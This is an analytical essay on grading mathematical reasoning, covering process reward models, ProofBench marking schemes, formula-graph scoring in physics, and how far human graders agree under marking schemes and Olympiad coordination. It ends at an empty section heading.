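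Gadetsky and colleagues train a scorer without annotators or answer keys. Their method places a plus or minus sign after each step and measures the probability an existing language model assigns to those signs. It does this for several solutions together, then trains the scorer to pick the most plausible position for the first error in each. On the hardest of four sets of problems in ProcessBench, the benchmark of solutions with a marked first error, this scored 39.8, against 26.6 when the same language model judged solutions one at a time. Because the training uses no outside source of truth, the scorer depends on the original model's existing judgments of what is correct.

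### Where rollout labels go wrong

A ProcessBench score is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two rates: how often a scorer finds the exact first error in a flawed solution, and how often it passes a sound one. A low value for either rate pulls the score down. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used these scores to compare sources of labels. They also had each scorer choose among eight solutions to a problem and counted how often the chosen solution had the right answer.

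| Source of labels | Training solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answer chosen from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model grader | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order reverses between the last two columns. The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. But we would expect a reversal from the definitions, because rollout labels measure the chance of a right answer, which helps in choosing answers, while human labels measure correctness, which helps in finding errors. The human labels covered different solutions from the others, so only the comparison between the model grader and the rollouts is direct.

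The rollout scorer did best of the three on the easiest problems and fell behind as the problems got harder. On one Olympiad set it passed only 41% of the sound solutions, compared with 97% for the scorer trained on a model grader's labels. On hard problems, a solver often fails even after a good step. To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions in which the rollouts and the model grader placed the first error at the same step. This removed about 60% of the data, and the resulting scorer found errors about as well as the one trained on all of the model grader's labels.

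*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error in rollout labels. A wrong step can be labelled good because the solver later corrects itself, and a correct step can be labelled bad because the solver later makes a mistake. When hard labels from seven solvers were compared with human labels in PRM800K, their accuracy ranged from 61% to 67%, and larger solvers did no better than small ones trained for mathematics. A stronger solver makes fewer mistakes after a correct step, but it also recovers from more wrong steps.

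Their first fix deals with self-correction. A model grader reads every successful rollout, and any rollout that explicitly revises the step being scored counts as a failure for that step. If the grader treated solver A's halving as a revision of "There are 10 pairs", the score for step 2 would fall from 0.9 to 0, which matches the fact that the step is wrong. For one general-purpose solver with seven billion parameters, this fix raised the F1 of the labels (here the ordinary F1, calculated over single steps) from 0.52 to 0.69.

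Later slips are harder to detect, because a failed continuation doesn't show whether the step before it was sound. Xie and colleagues therefore train the scorer, let it score its own training steps, replace any label that differs strongly from its score and train it again. On ProcessBench, a scorer trained on the raw rollout labels reached 30.4. Adjusting the labels for self-correction raised this to 44.3, and adding the repeated training raised it to 57.4. The repeated training assumes that when the scorer and a label disagree sharply, the label is usually wrong. That is plausible only after the adjustment for self-correction has removed many of the bad labels.

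Rollout labels also contain sampling noise. If a solver's true chance of success is 0.5, an estimate from 16 rollouts has a standard error of 0.125. Estimates of progress are noisier because progress is the difference between two such estimates, which has a standard error of about 0.18. With an error that large, a step that really adds 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from one that adds nothing. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.025 would take about 800 rollouts from each of the two prefixes.

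Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a scorer to estimate both the chance of success and how far to trust that estimate. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the training uses the probability of that result under the scorer's whole distribution of possible chances, rather than treating it as proof that the chance is 0.75. They tested it by choosing among 16 solutions to maths problems with images. Accuracy was on average 1.29 to 3.37 points higher than with a standard scorer, depending on the underlying model. The gain doesn't come from better estimates alone, because the new scorer's choices also included a penalty for uncertain steps, which the standard scorer couldn't apply.

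### Too much credit

Another problem, which affects human labels too, is that correct steps can far outnumber wrong ones. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions reach a correct answer. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that training on so many correct steps teaches scorers to approve whatever sounds plausible. One widely used scorer with seven billion parameters recognised 95% of right steps but only 31% of wrong ones. Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, since another scorer in the same comparison, GenPRM-7B, recognised only 52% of right steps but 74% of wrong ones. The share of correct solutions is low partly because Lightman and colleagues chose to show labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers.

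Agrawal and colleagues show that false approvals do more lasting damage than false rejections when a scorer chooses among many solutions. Suppose it gives each solution a yes or a no and picks one of those with a yes. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are right and *α* the share of wrong ones that get a yes. If every right solution gets a yes, then with many samples the chance of picking a right one approaches:

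*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*α*)

If one solution in five is right, and a scorer approves every right solution and half of the wrong ones, the share of approved solutions that are right is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one in three. Sampling more solutions doesn't raise this share. If a scorer instead rejects many right solutions but approves no wrong ones, every solution it approves is right, though it takes more samples to get one approved.

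PRISM, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, trains a scorer on pairs of steps that continue the same prefix, one right and one wrong, and rewards it for scoring the right one higher. On PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in single steps, PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps approved from 69.3% to 47.1%. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To reach about 220,000, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong continuations of an earlier prefix. Such a step may be true and may even follow from the prefix, but it counts as wrong because it comes too early. PRISM's scores therefore partly measure whether a solver keeps to the expected order, and a solver who rightly skips an obvious line could get a lower score.

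### Minimum, product or mean

To rank whole solutions, developers have to turn a list of step scores into one number. Three invented solutions show how much can depend on the rule:

| Step scores | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 3 steps at 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 9 steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.86 |

Multiplying the step scores ranks the short, shaky solution above the long, careful one, because every extra step lowers the product a little. Taking the minimum avoids this but uses only the worst step's score. Taking the mean ranks the solution with an almost certainly false step second, which is hard to defend for a proof.

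In practice, how step scores are combined can make little difference. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum of the step scores, counting neutral steps as good in one version of each and as bad in the other. Three of the four versions scored between 77.4% and 77.8%, and the product with neutral steps counted as good scored 78.2%. They adopted that version and noted its slight bias against longer solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues got marginally better results with the last step's score alone than with the product.

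The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores measure. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, their product is the probability that the solution contains no error. If each score is the chance of success after a step, the last one already takes the whole solution into account, and multiplying would count the same risk several times. For example, if a solver has a 0.5 chance of success after each of three steps and then finishes correctly, multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.125 for a correct solution. Progress scores, which measure how much each step changes the chance of success, should be added, since their sum is the total change.

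Step scores don't always measure the same thing. Zhang and colleagues found that, in several existing process reward models, the lowest score often fell on the step that states the final answer. Using the lowest step score to grade the whole solution then amounts to grading the outcome rather than the steps.

The combining rule matters more when developers have no step labels and train only on whether the final answer was right. Jia and colleagues start from the principle that a chain is as strong as its weakest link, which would mean taking the highest error probability of any prefix. When they trained a scorer this way, it soon gave meaningful scores only at the end, because the last prefix contains the whole solution and is enough to predict the answer. Averaging has the opposite fault, since it spreads the blame over every step. They settled on a weighted sum of the error probabilities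 *e*ₜ:

combined score = sum of *w*ₜ × *e*ₜ, where *w*ₜ is proportional to exp(*e*ₜ / *α*)

The developer chooses *α*. A small value brings the result close to the maximum, and a large one brings it close to the mean. For two prefixes with error probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, the maximum is 0.9 and the mean is 0.5. The formula gives 0.89 with *α* = 0.2 and 0.65 with *α* = 1.

With *α* = 1, the scorer reached 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels for the same solutions. Jia and colleagues chose this *α* using one of the four ProcessBench sets, so the result for that set is slightly inflated. In another experiment, *α* = 0.2 worked best. The method also treats a correct final answer as evidence that every step was correct, which fails for solutions like the sum from 1 to 10.

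### Why an exact progress score would be a solver

All these scorers are approximations, and better labels would improve them. For progress, though, there is a limit that better labels can't remove.

If a theorem has a proof, a solver can finish from any prefix whose steps are all valid, because it can ignore the prefix and write out the whole proof underneath. Testing whether a proof can still be finished therefore doesn't separate useful steps from useless ones, since a page of true but irrelevant statements passes just as half a proof does. Hard labels are the practical version of this test. With a strong enough solver and enough rollouts, every valid step would get a 1. If the solver may also retract earlier steps, false ones would get a 1 too, which is why Uesato and colleagues' rule excludes solutions that have to undo the step.

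The amount of work left does separate them. Let *L*(*P*) be the length, in symbols, of the shortest text that completes a proof from prefix *P*. A valid new step can't increase this length, because the rest of the proof can ignore it. Nor can it reduce the length by more than the step's own length, because the step and the new remainder together would then have been a shorter completion all along. So:

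0 ≤ *L*(*P*ₜ₋₁) − *L*(*P*ₜ) ≤ length of *s*ₜ

An irrelevant step scores 0, a step on a shortest route scores its full length, and a helpful but long-winded step scores in between.

No program can compute *L* for every statement, because a program that did, returning "infinite" where no proof exists, would decide which statements are provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this is impossible for first-order logic, a standard language for formal proofs. If a proof is known to exist, a program can find the shortest one by checking every possible text in order of length. But no upper limit on the search time can be computed from the theorem's length.

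An exact score would also be enough to find proofs. Anyone with a program for *L* could try every possible next step, keep one that reduced *L* by the step's full length, and repeat until nothing was left to prove. This would produce a shortest proof and require no understanding of the subject. Rules that scored progress exactly would therefore be at least as hard to write as a program that finds the proofs.

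Even *L* differs slightly from what a human grader means by progress. If a proof by induction is slightly longer than the shortest proof, its opening steps may score 0, although a mathematician would give them credit.

The reply to this argument is that graders don't need an exact score. They can fix one solver, its instructions, its sampling settings and random seeds, the number of rollouts and the program that checks answers. Anyone who repeats the procedure should then get the same number for the same prefix, apart from small differences between machines. The procedure covers every path and requires no judgement. It measures how likely this solver is to succeed from that prefix, and the score is valid only if that is what the grader wants to know.

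Such scores can be useful despite their errors. In the Math-Shepherd experiments, Wang, Li and colleagues used a scorer trained on rollout labels to choose among 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter model. The scorer chose a right answer for 93.2% of school maths problems and 44.5% of harder ones, compared with 88.0% and 39.4% when picking the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues, using a newer solver and only eight solutions per problem, found no such advantage on average.

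A fixed solver also has to suit the difficulty of the problem. If the solver reaches the right answer from every prefix, they all score 1, and if it fails from every prefix, they all score 0. Either way, the scores can't show which steps helped.

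## Marking schemes and solutions they did not foresee

Examiners usually judge progress by comparing an attempt with a known solution. A marking scheme gives points for the stages of that solution, so it works well for attempts that follow it. An unfinished attempt that takes another route may contain none of those stages, even if it is most of the way to a proof.

### One scheme, entry by entry

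Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) concerns a polynomial *P* of degree *n* with real coefficients, no repeated roots and *P*(0) ≠ 0. For some *k* smaller than *n*, every real factor of *P* with degree *k* has a zero coefficient. Contestants have to prove that *P* has a root that is not real.

The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. It needs only *k* + 1 of the roots, so we can assume *P* has degree *k* + 1. Leaving out one root at a time gives *k* + 1 factors of degree *k*, each with a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients can't be zero, which leaves *k* − 1 positions, so two of the factors have a zero in the same position. A short calculation then shows that the polynomial whose roots are the ones these two factors share has two zero coefficients in a row, which is impossible if its roots are all real and distinct.

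Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print a marking scheme for this problem. In outline, it has these entries:

| Entry | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| 1. Reduce the problem to degree *k* + 1 and set up the proof, or prove the case *k* = 1 completely | 1 point |
| 2. Show that two factors have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 points |
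| 3. Deduce that a smaller polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 points |
| 4. Prove that such a polynomial can't have all its roots real and distinct | 2 points, or 1 for a partial proof |
| No justification for the reduction in 1 | at most 6 in total |
| Flawed proof of the claim in 4 | at most 5 in total |
| Attempt stops after 2 | at most 3 in total |
| Minor gaps, such as not using the fact that two roots differ | minus 1 |
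| Unjustified reduction, theorems merely stated, specific examples only, or the remark that no root is zero | no credit |

The points for the four numbered checkpoints add up to 7. The other entries are caps, a deduction and a list of things that earn nothing. Some of these entries require almost no judgment from the grader. For example, an attempt that stops after checkpoint 2 can earn at most 1 + 2 = 3 points, so the cap of 3 doesn't change its score.

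Others need judgement. Suppose an attempt earns the first three checkpoints in full, for 5 points, but its proof of the last claim has a gap. If the grader calls that proof partial, it earns 1 point and the total is 6. If the grader calls it flawed, the cap applies and the total is 5. The scheme has no rule for telling a partial proof from a flawed one.

"Minor gaps" is just as open to interpretation. The calculation in checkpoint 3 leads to (*r*₁ − *r*₂)*b* = 0, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ come from two different roots and *b* is the coefficient in question. This implies *b* = 0 only because the roots differ. A strict grader might decide that an attempt which never uses this fact hasn't proved checkpoint 3 at all, and withhold both points. But the scheme lists this gap as an example of a minor one, so the grader deducts one point. For any other gap, the grader has to decide whether it is about as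 small as this one.

### ProofBench

The scheme comes from ProofBench, a set of 145 problems from six mathematics contests held between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1-0528 each attempted every problem, producing 435 solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the marking scheme for each problem, working from the problem and its reference solutions. It was instructed to put at least 4 of the 7 points on the main idea and to apply only the largest deduction. Experts judged about 85% of the final schemes to be reasonable and of high quality.

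Ma and colleagues had refined the instructions with the help of two experts, who found recurring faults in earlier drafts. Many drafts gave partial credit for merely stating a lemma or formula. The drafts also tended to base partial credit on the official solution. For one problem from a 2024 American contest, the generated schemes gave points for steps of the official proof, whereas the contest's own scheme gave them according to the strength of the bound a contestant proved. The contest's scheme is more robust because a contestant can earn its points by any method that yields the bound.

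Ma and colleagues recruited five experts with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, a hard undergraduate contest. Three of them graded ProofBench, and the other two worked mainly on a later experiment. The graders were to use the marking scheme as a detailed reference for the expected route, not as a rigid checklist, so that valid alternatives would get credit. For the 41% of solutions that two experts graded, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. They discussed any larger difference until they agreed.

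That figure is less impressive than it looks. The median final score was 1, so a grader who gave every solution 1 point would have come within a point of at least half the final scores. A one-point margin also treats 6 and 7 as agreement, although only 7 means a fully correct proof. And the experts could read a model's assessment before settling on a grade, which may have made their scores more similar.

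### What a scheme adds for a model grader

Ma and colleagues then had six models grade the same solutions and compared the results with the experts' scores. The mean error is the average gap in points, whichever way it goes. The bias is the average gap with its sign, so a positive bias means generous marking. For o3, the results depended heavily on what it saw besides the problem and the solution:

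| Material given to o3 | Mean error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1.680 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.330 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.069 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.964 | −0.01 |

The scheme helped the other five graders too. All five did slightly better with the scheme alone than with both the scheme and the reference solution. Without either, o3 gave weak proofs (those the experts scored from 0 to 2) an average of 1.7 points too many. It rated one solution to a 2022 Putnam problem as essentially correct and gave it 7. With the reference and scheme, it found that an inequality in the argument fails for some values and gave it 1.

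However, the experts had used the same schemes. A model given the scheme may come closer to their scores because it applies the same conventions rather than because it understands the proof better. To test this, Ma and colleagues kept the experts' scores and gave o3 a new scheme for each problem. The mean error rose from 0.964 to 1.156 with a new set that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the same prompt, and to 1.196 with a set that o3 wrote itself. Both are still better than the 1.330 for the reference solution alone, so the new schemes kept between a third and a half of the original schemes' advantage. This estimate is rough because the errors have margins of about 0.12 either way. Still, the results mean that two acceptable schemes for the same problem, even two by the same model, lead the same grader to different scores.

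Another experiment compared flexible instructions, under which the grader was to use the scheme as guidance and credit valid alternatives, with literal instructions, under which it was to follow the scheme and penalise departures. Rank agreement here is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1, if the grader ranks the solutions to a problem in the opposite order from the experts, to 1, if the order is the same.

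| Grader | Mean error, flexible | Mean error, literal | Rank agreement, flexible | Rank agreement, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.095 | 0.502 | 0.457 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.266 | 0.476 | 0.443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 | 1.231 | 0.529 | 0.475 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that strong graders can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need stricter guidance. But the weaker graders may have improved only because literal instructions made them harsher. Those instructions lowered the average score each grader gave by 0.3 to 0.4 points. The two weaker models had been too generous, by 0.76 and 0.63 points, so harsher marking brought them closer to the experts. The marking of o3 had been about right on average and became too harsh. All three got worse at ranking the solutions, which suggests that the literal instructions made them stricter but no better at telling stronger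 solutions from weaker ones.

The best design, ProofGrader, gives o3 the reference solution, the scheme and the flexible instructions, runs it five times and takes the median score. Its mean error was 0.926. In a further test on 29 problems from 2025, it had to pick the best of 16 proofs for each problem. Experts gave the proofs it chose an average of 4.14 points out of 7. The best available proofs averaged 4.62, and those chosen by a grader that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48.

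Ma and colleagues also read 50 solutions that ProofGrader had misjudged, and found that several of the mistakes came from using a marking scheme. ProofGrader gave too much credit to solutions laid out like the scheme, with matching sections and lemmas, even when the central claim was false. It also sometimes penalized one error twice, by withholding the points for several checkpoints and then applying a deduction, so an attempt with substantial progress scored 0.

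The three solvers and all the graders except GPT-4o (2024) date from 2025. The best solver in ProofBench scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems, whereas *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 reached 98% on the 2026 USAMO. Current graders may well make smaller errors, but they would still have to work from a scheme that someone wrote before seeing the solution.

### Routes that nobody listed

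A marking scheme cannot list every proof a theorem might have. It can still cover all complete proofs by adding a rule that any complete and correct proof earns 7 points, although the grader then has to check unlisted proofs without help from the checkpoints. Incomplete attempts are harder to grade because their score depends on how far the solver got, and the checkpoints measure progress only along the listed route.

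An attempt at the USAMO problem might prove only the case *k* = 2. Suppose *P* has three different nonzero real roots *p*, *q* and *r*. The sums *p* + *q* and *p* + *r* can't both be zero, because then *q* would equal *r*. So at least one of the factors (*x* − *p*)(*x* − *q*) and (*x* − *p*)(*x* − *r*) has no zero coefficient, which contradicts the assumption about *P*. This argument is correct and settles the problem for infinitely many polynomials.

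The scheme gives 1 point for a complete proof of the case *k* = 1 and nothing for specific examples. Graders could score *k* = 2 differently without misreading the scheme. One may regard it as a specific example and give 0. Another may treat it like *k* = 1 and give 1 point. A third may notice that "then *q* would equal *r*" is the calculation from checkpoint 3 in its smallest case, and give 2 or 3 points.

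To credit a solution that the marking scheme doesn't list, a grader has to decide that its steps play the same role as the listed ones. ProofGrader instructs the model to match the steps of a different valid method to checkpoints with the same logical role. The instructions don't define "logical role", and it is hard to see how they could do so for all of mathematics. Two steps may be alike in some respects but not others. For example, both may show that some coefficient is zero, but only one may work for every *k*.

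The question matters beyond contests. Ma and colleagues note that the training reward for QED-Nano, a small proof-writing model, uses ProofGrader's style of marking, so it also needs a rule for unfamiliar methods. On research questions such as those in First Proof, a correct proof may be new to everyone, including the graders.

### Listing more routes

The most direct remedy is to include more approaches in the marking scheme. In their prompt for writing schemes, Ma and colleagues request a separate chain of checkpoints for each legitimate approach in the official solution. The grader awards the total from the highest-scoring chain only, counting any shared step once. Without this rule, a solver could gain marks by starting several approaches and finishing none. If the opening stages of two chains are worth 3 points each, adding them would give 6 out of 7 for two unfinished solutions, while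 taking the higher total gives 3.

The USAMO scheme does this on a small scale by accepting either of two standard proofs of the claim in checkpoint 4. But every chain is still a route someone knew in advance. A model that writes schemes from the official solutions will mostly list the official routes, as the reviewers complained.

MathArena, a platform from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on mathematics, has people grade or review the models' solutions. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that MathArena's experts wrote a marking scheme by hand for each of the ten problems in a 2025 undergraduate contest, then graded the solutions themselves. For the 2026 USAMO, a jury of models graded first, and people then reviewed every solution. Reviewers can judge an approach the scheme doesn't list when they see it, instead of having to predict it. This takes a lot of expert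 time, and MathArena's proof contests are so small (six problems in the USAMO) that its developers advise against using them to rank models.

### Crediting the ancestors of a matched step

Physics offers a partly mechanical alternative. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-Physics*, turn each reference solution into a graph whose nodes are formulas. An arrow from one formula to another means that the second depends on the first. (The method is unrelated to PRISM, the way of training step scorers on pairs of steps.) A program looks for the graph's formulas in the solver's text. When it finds one, it credits that formula and all its ancestors, meaning everything in the graph that leads to it:

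score = (matched formulas and their ancestors) / all formulas in the graph

Suppose a block slides without friction from height *h* onto a table, sticks to an identical block, and the pair slides off the edge and falls a distance *H* to the floor. The solver has to find the horizontal distance *R* that the pair travels while falling. A reference solution might contain four formulas:

1. Speed before the collision: *v* = √(2*gh*)
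2. Speed after the collision, from 1: *u* = √(*gh*/2)
3. Time to fall: *t* = √(2*H*/*g*)
4. Distance, from 2 and 3: *R* = √(*hH*)

A solver who writes only formula 2 also gets credit for formula 1 and scores 2/4. A solver who writes only formula 3 scores 1/4, because the fall doesn't depend on the collision. A cruder rule that credits everything listed before a match would give the second solver 3/4.

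The program compares formulas by their solutions, so they don't need to look alike. It inserts the known constants, picks one variable at random, assigns random values to the others and solves both equations for the chosen variable. It repeats this up to 40 times and accepts a match if at least ten trials succeed and none gives different solutions. Graders who use the same graph and the same extracted formulas will therefore reach the same score, unless the random numbers change the result.

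A solver who takes an unlisted route can still lose points. Instead of finding the time, a solver could write the equation of the falling path, *H* = *gR*²/(2*u*²), which is correct and leads straight to the answer. If that solver has found *u* but slips in the last line of algebra, the program matches only formula 2 and gives 2/4. A solver who finds *u* and *t* and then makes a similar slip gets 3/4. The two have made about the same progress, but the first scores lower because the graph contains nothing that matches the path equation. Zhao and colleagues' instructions for building a graph allow only formulas from the reference solution.

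The rule can also give too much credit. Every formula in the graph is an ancestor of the final answer, so a correct final answer earns full marks for the process even if the solver guessed it. The solver who reached 17 × 24 = 408 through two cancelling mistakes would also get full marks. In such cases, the process score reflects only whether the final answer is correct.

Zhao and colleagues prove that their rule is the only one that satisfies three conditions: it credits every matched formula, it credits the ancestors of anything it credits, and it credits nothing else. The proof is short because the conditions are almost a restatement of the rule. The rule depends on the assumption that anyone who reaches a formula must have achieved everything that leads to it in the reference solution. This assumption fails when someone takes another route or guesses.

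A test of the method compared its scores with those of human experts on 70 solutions by DeepSeek-V3. Agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.346, against 0.294 for a model grader that gave only 0 or 1 and 0.213 for an earlier step-by-step method. With 70 solutions, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so the lead over the model grader could be due to chance. The benchmark also leaves out problems that need an answer in words, which a formula matcher couldn't grade.

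### Grading without a scheme

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *StepMathAgent* that nobody can list all the ways of solving a problem, so their system needs no scoring criteria or reference answer. A model divides the solution into logical steps and labels each one correct, incorrect, or correct but meaningless. The last label is for a step that is right in itself but rests on an earlier mistake. For a proof, the score is ten times the share of steps labelled correct.

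No route is unforeseen under this procedure, but the model has to judge every step unaided. Yang and colleagues compared it with simply asking the same models to grade the solution and its process. These are the correlations with human scores on proofs, where 1 would be a perfect linear match:

| Model | Asked directly | With StepMathAgent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| GLM-4 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
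| Qwen-turbo | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The procedure did worse than asking the model directly for four of the five models, even though the human scores came from the same formula, applied to labels from six annotators. The models date from 2024, and the set has only about 50 proof problems. On problems with a numerical answer, the best version of StepMathAgent reached 0.78, slightly ahead of the best direct grader.

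The share of correct steps in a proof also doesn't naturally account for what the proof leaves out. A proof that handles the easy case correctly and never mentions the hard one may contain no incorrect step. Yang and colleagues provide an optional module that rejects steps with missing premises or conclusions, but the model then has to identify what the proof needed. A marking scheme supplies that information, and o3's error in ProofBench was much larger without one.

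*The Illusion of What If* (2026) combines the two approaches to grade explanations of what would have happened if some fact had been different. A program builds a graph of causes and effects from the response, and one score measures whether those causal links are valid. A separate score comes from a rubric fixed in advance for each question. Unlike the graph, the rubric doesn't adapt to the route the response takes, so the second score can still miss merits that the rubric doesn't list.

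### Why Sadler thinks preset criteria cannot be enough

Teachers faced these difficulties long before language models existed. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) examines the university practice of judging a work separately on several announced criteria and combining the results with a formula. Sadler argues that such a system is *indeterminate*, meaning that its criteria and formula can't produce a fully valid grade for every work. He distinguishes this from ambiguity, which more information could clear up. A clearer definition of "coherent" would reduce ambiguity, but it wouldn't help with an essay whose main strength isn't among the criteria.

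Lists of criteria for written work usually have between six and twelve items, but Sadler had collected more than 50 criteria from published lists, and he says even that collection was incomplete. Any list is therefore a sample, and some works will have important features outside it. He proposes that a list is sufficient only if nobody can find or invent an outstanding work that falls short on some criterion, or a mediocre work that does well on all of them.

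A longer list has other problems. Teachers interpret the wording of most criteria in context, so two criteria that look separate on paper may overlap when a teacher applies them. Experienced graders also recognise some qualities that they cannot put into words. The formula that adds the scores lets a high mark for presentation make up for failing to address the question. It also ignores combinations of qualities that matter only together, and six criteria have 15 possible pairs and 42 larger combinations.

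Sadler also describes teachers who think a work is brilliant but find that the formula gives it a middling grade. They may raise the scores on individual criteria until the total matches their judgment. In other cases, the teacher can name the decisive quality, but it isn't among the announced criteria. Counting it would break the understanding with students that only those criteria matter, but ignoring it would give a grade the teacher believes is wrong. A grader faces the same choice when a proof takes a route that the marking scheme doesn't list.

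Sadler limits his argument to open-ended work such as essays, designs and performances. He excludes tasks where the criteria cover everything that quality means, such as a problem-solving method judged only on whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles hard cases. In mathematics, a complete proof judged only on validity looks more like those excluded tasks. Giving partial credit is closer to grading an essay, because a promising idea, a useful special case and a nearly finished calculation are different kinds of merit with no common unit.

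His evidence is also limited to conversations with academics, and he gives no figures for how often the mismatches occur. He treats an expert's overall impression as a possible guide to the true grade, but concedes that nobody can check it independently. Overall impressions also have well-documented faults. A grader may mark a mediocre essay too harshly after reading several good ones, or become more lenient as they work through the pile.

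### Rules for applying the rules

A scheme writer can try to remove judgement by adding definitions. Suppose the first rule deducts a point for a minor gap. A second rule might define a gap as minor if a competent reader could fill it in one line. Graders will then disagree about who is competent and what fits in a line, and the writer will need a third rule to settle that. Each new rule contains words that someone has to apply to a particular proof, so adding rules never removes the need for judgement.

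Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed this regress in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't one more interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do. Research on university marking describes a more everyday version of the same difficulty. Bloxham writes in *Investigating assessment judgement in higher education* that written standards "need individual interpretation".

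The regress doesn't prove that mechanical grading is impossible, because a program can end it. A computer carries out an instruction without having to interpret it. Zhao and colleagues' formula matcher works without interpreting the word "equivalent", since its code tests solutions at random values and returns a verdict. But the matcher finds no match for the valid path equation, so someone still has to judge whether its verdict measures progress.

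### Worked examples and calibration

Defenders of marking schemes can reply that graders don't need a complete set of rules. People learn to apply words such as "minor" from examples, and a group that has discussed enough cases will usually grade the next one the same way. Before the main grading in ProofBench, two experts independently graded 108 solutions to 36 problems, discussed their disagreements and refined the protocol they then gave the other graders. They also divided the scale into four bands: incorrect (0), partial progress (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) and fully correct (7). When two graders discussed a disagreement, they first had to agree on the band. Whether a gap loses one point or two then matters less than whether the proof is nearly complete.

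This is a good answer for many practical purposes. A contest needs graders who treat similar scripts similarly, and a difference of one point on a few scripts may be tolerable. In the case of *k* = 2, a group could decide on 1 point, record the decision and apply it to every later script. The decision would be partly arbitrary but fair to the contestants.

3:16 AM's *Lonely*, an essay on vagueness in educational assessment, argues that training and finer criteria can reduce noise but can't locate the exact border of a vague word. Graders can agree on a border without finding the true one, if there is one. Their agreement settles how to grade the cases they have discussed, but it doesn't make the grades valid, since the graders may share the same mistaken preference for the official route.

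Examples also help less when a case is unlike all of them, as an unforeseen route may be. Graders then have to extend their past decisions by analogy, relying more on their mathematical training than on the written scheme. A new grader with only the scheme would lack part of what produced the agreement. Seeing an example didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro write schemes. In a comparison on 36 problems, both expert reviewers slightly preferred the schemes it wrote without first seeing a model scheme. ProofBench had no comparison group of human graders who skipped the calibration, so its 87.5% agreement doesn't show how much the calibration contributed.

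## How far expert graders agree

Examiners apply written marking schemes to millions of exam scripts, so their records are some of the best evidence of how closely trained people can agree. Examiners agree closely about school mathematics and much less about essays. There is less evidence about research mathematics, and much of it comes from First Proof, a project that has had about 30 mathematicians at a time referee proofs by AI systems.

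### How Olympiads and school exams settle a mark

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, two sides mark every script. Each team's leader and deputy leader read their own contestants' work and decide what score to ask for. Coordinators appointed by the host country read the same scripts against the marking scheme. When the two sides meet, the leaders can translate the script and point out ideas the coordinators missed, while the coordinators know how they treated similar work from other countries. If the two sides can't agree, the script goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator and, as a last resort, to the jury of team leaders.

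The two sides meet and agree on a single score. That score is weak evidence of how far two experts would agree unaided, because the results don't include the scores each side had in mind before the meeting. One side also has a reason to ask for a higher score.

British maths exams have no such meeting, so their mark schemes must specify more in advance. They usually divide a question's marks into *method marks*, for a correct approach, and *accuracy marks*, for a correct result from that approach. *Follow-through marks* reward work that would be correct if an earlier wrong answer were right.

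Suppose part (a) asks for the average speed of a car that covers 150 km in 2.5 hours, and part (b) asks how long the car would take to cover 210 km at that speed. Each part has one method mark and one accuracy mark. A candidate writes:

- (a) 150 ÷ 2.5 = 50 km/h
- (b) 210 ÷ 50 = 4.2 hours

Both answers are wrong, since the correct speed is 60 km/h and the correct time is 3.5 hours. The candidate loses the accuracy mark in (a) but keeps both method marks. With follow-through, the candidate also gets the accuracy mark in (b), for a total of 3 out of 4 instead of 2.

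Follow-through marking is a convention that counts a step as right if it follows correctly from a false one. Schemes often withhold follow-through marks when the mistake made the later work easier, so the examiner still has to judge whether it did.

### How often a script gets the definitive grade

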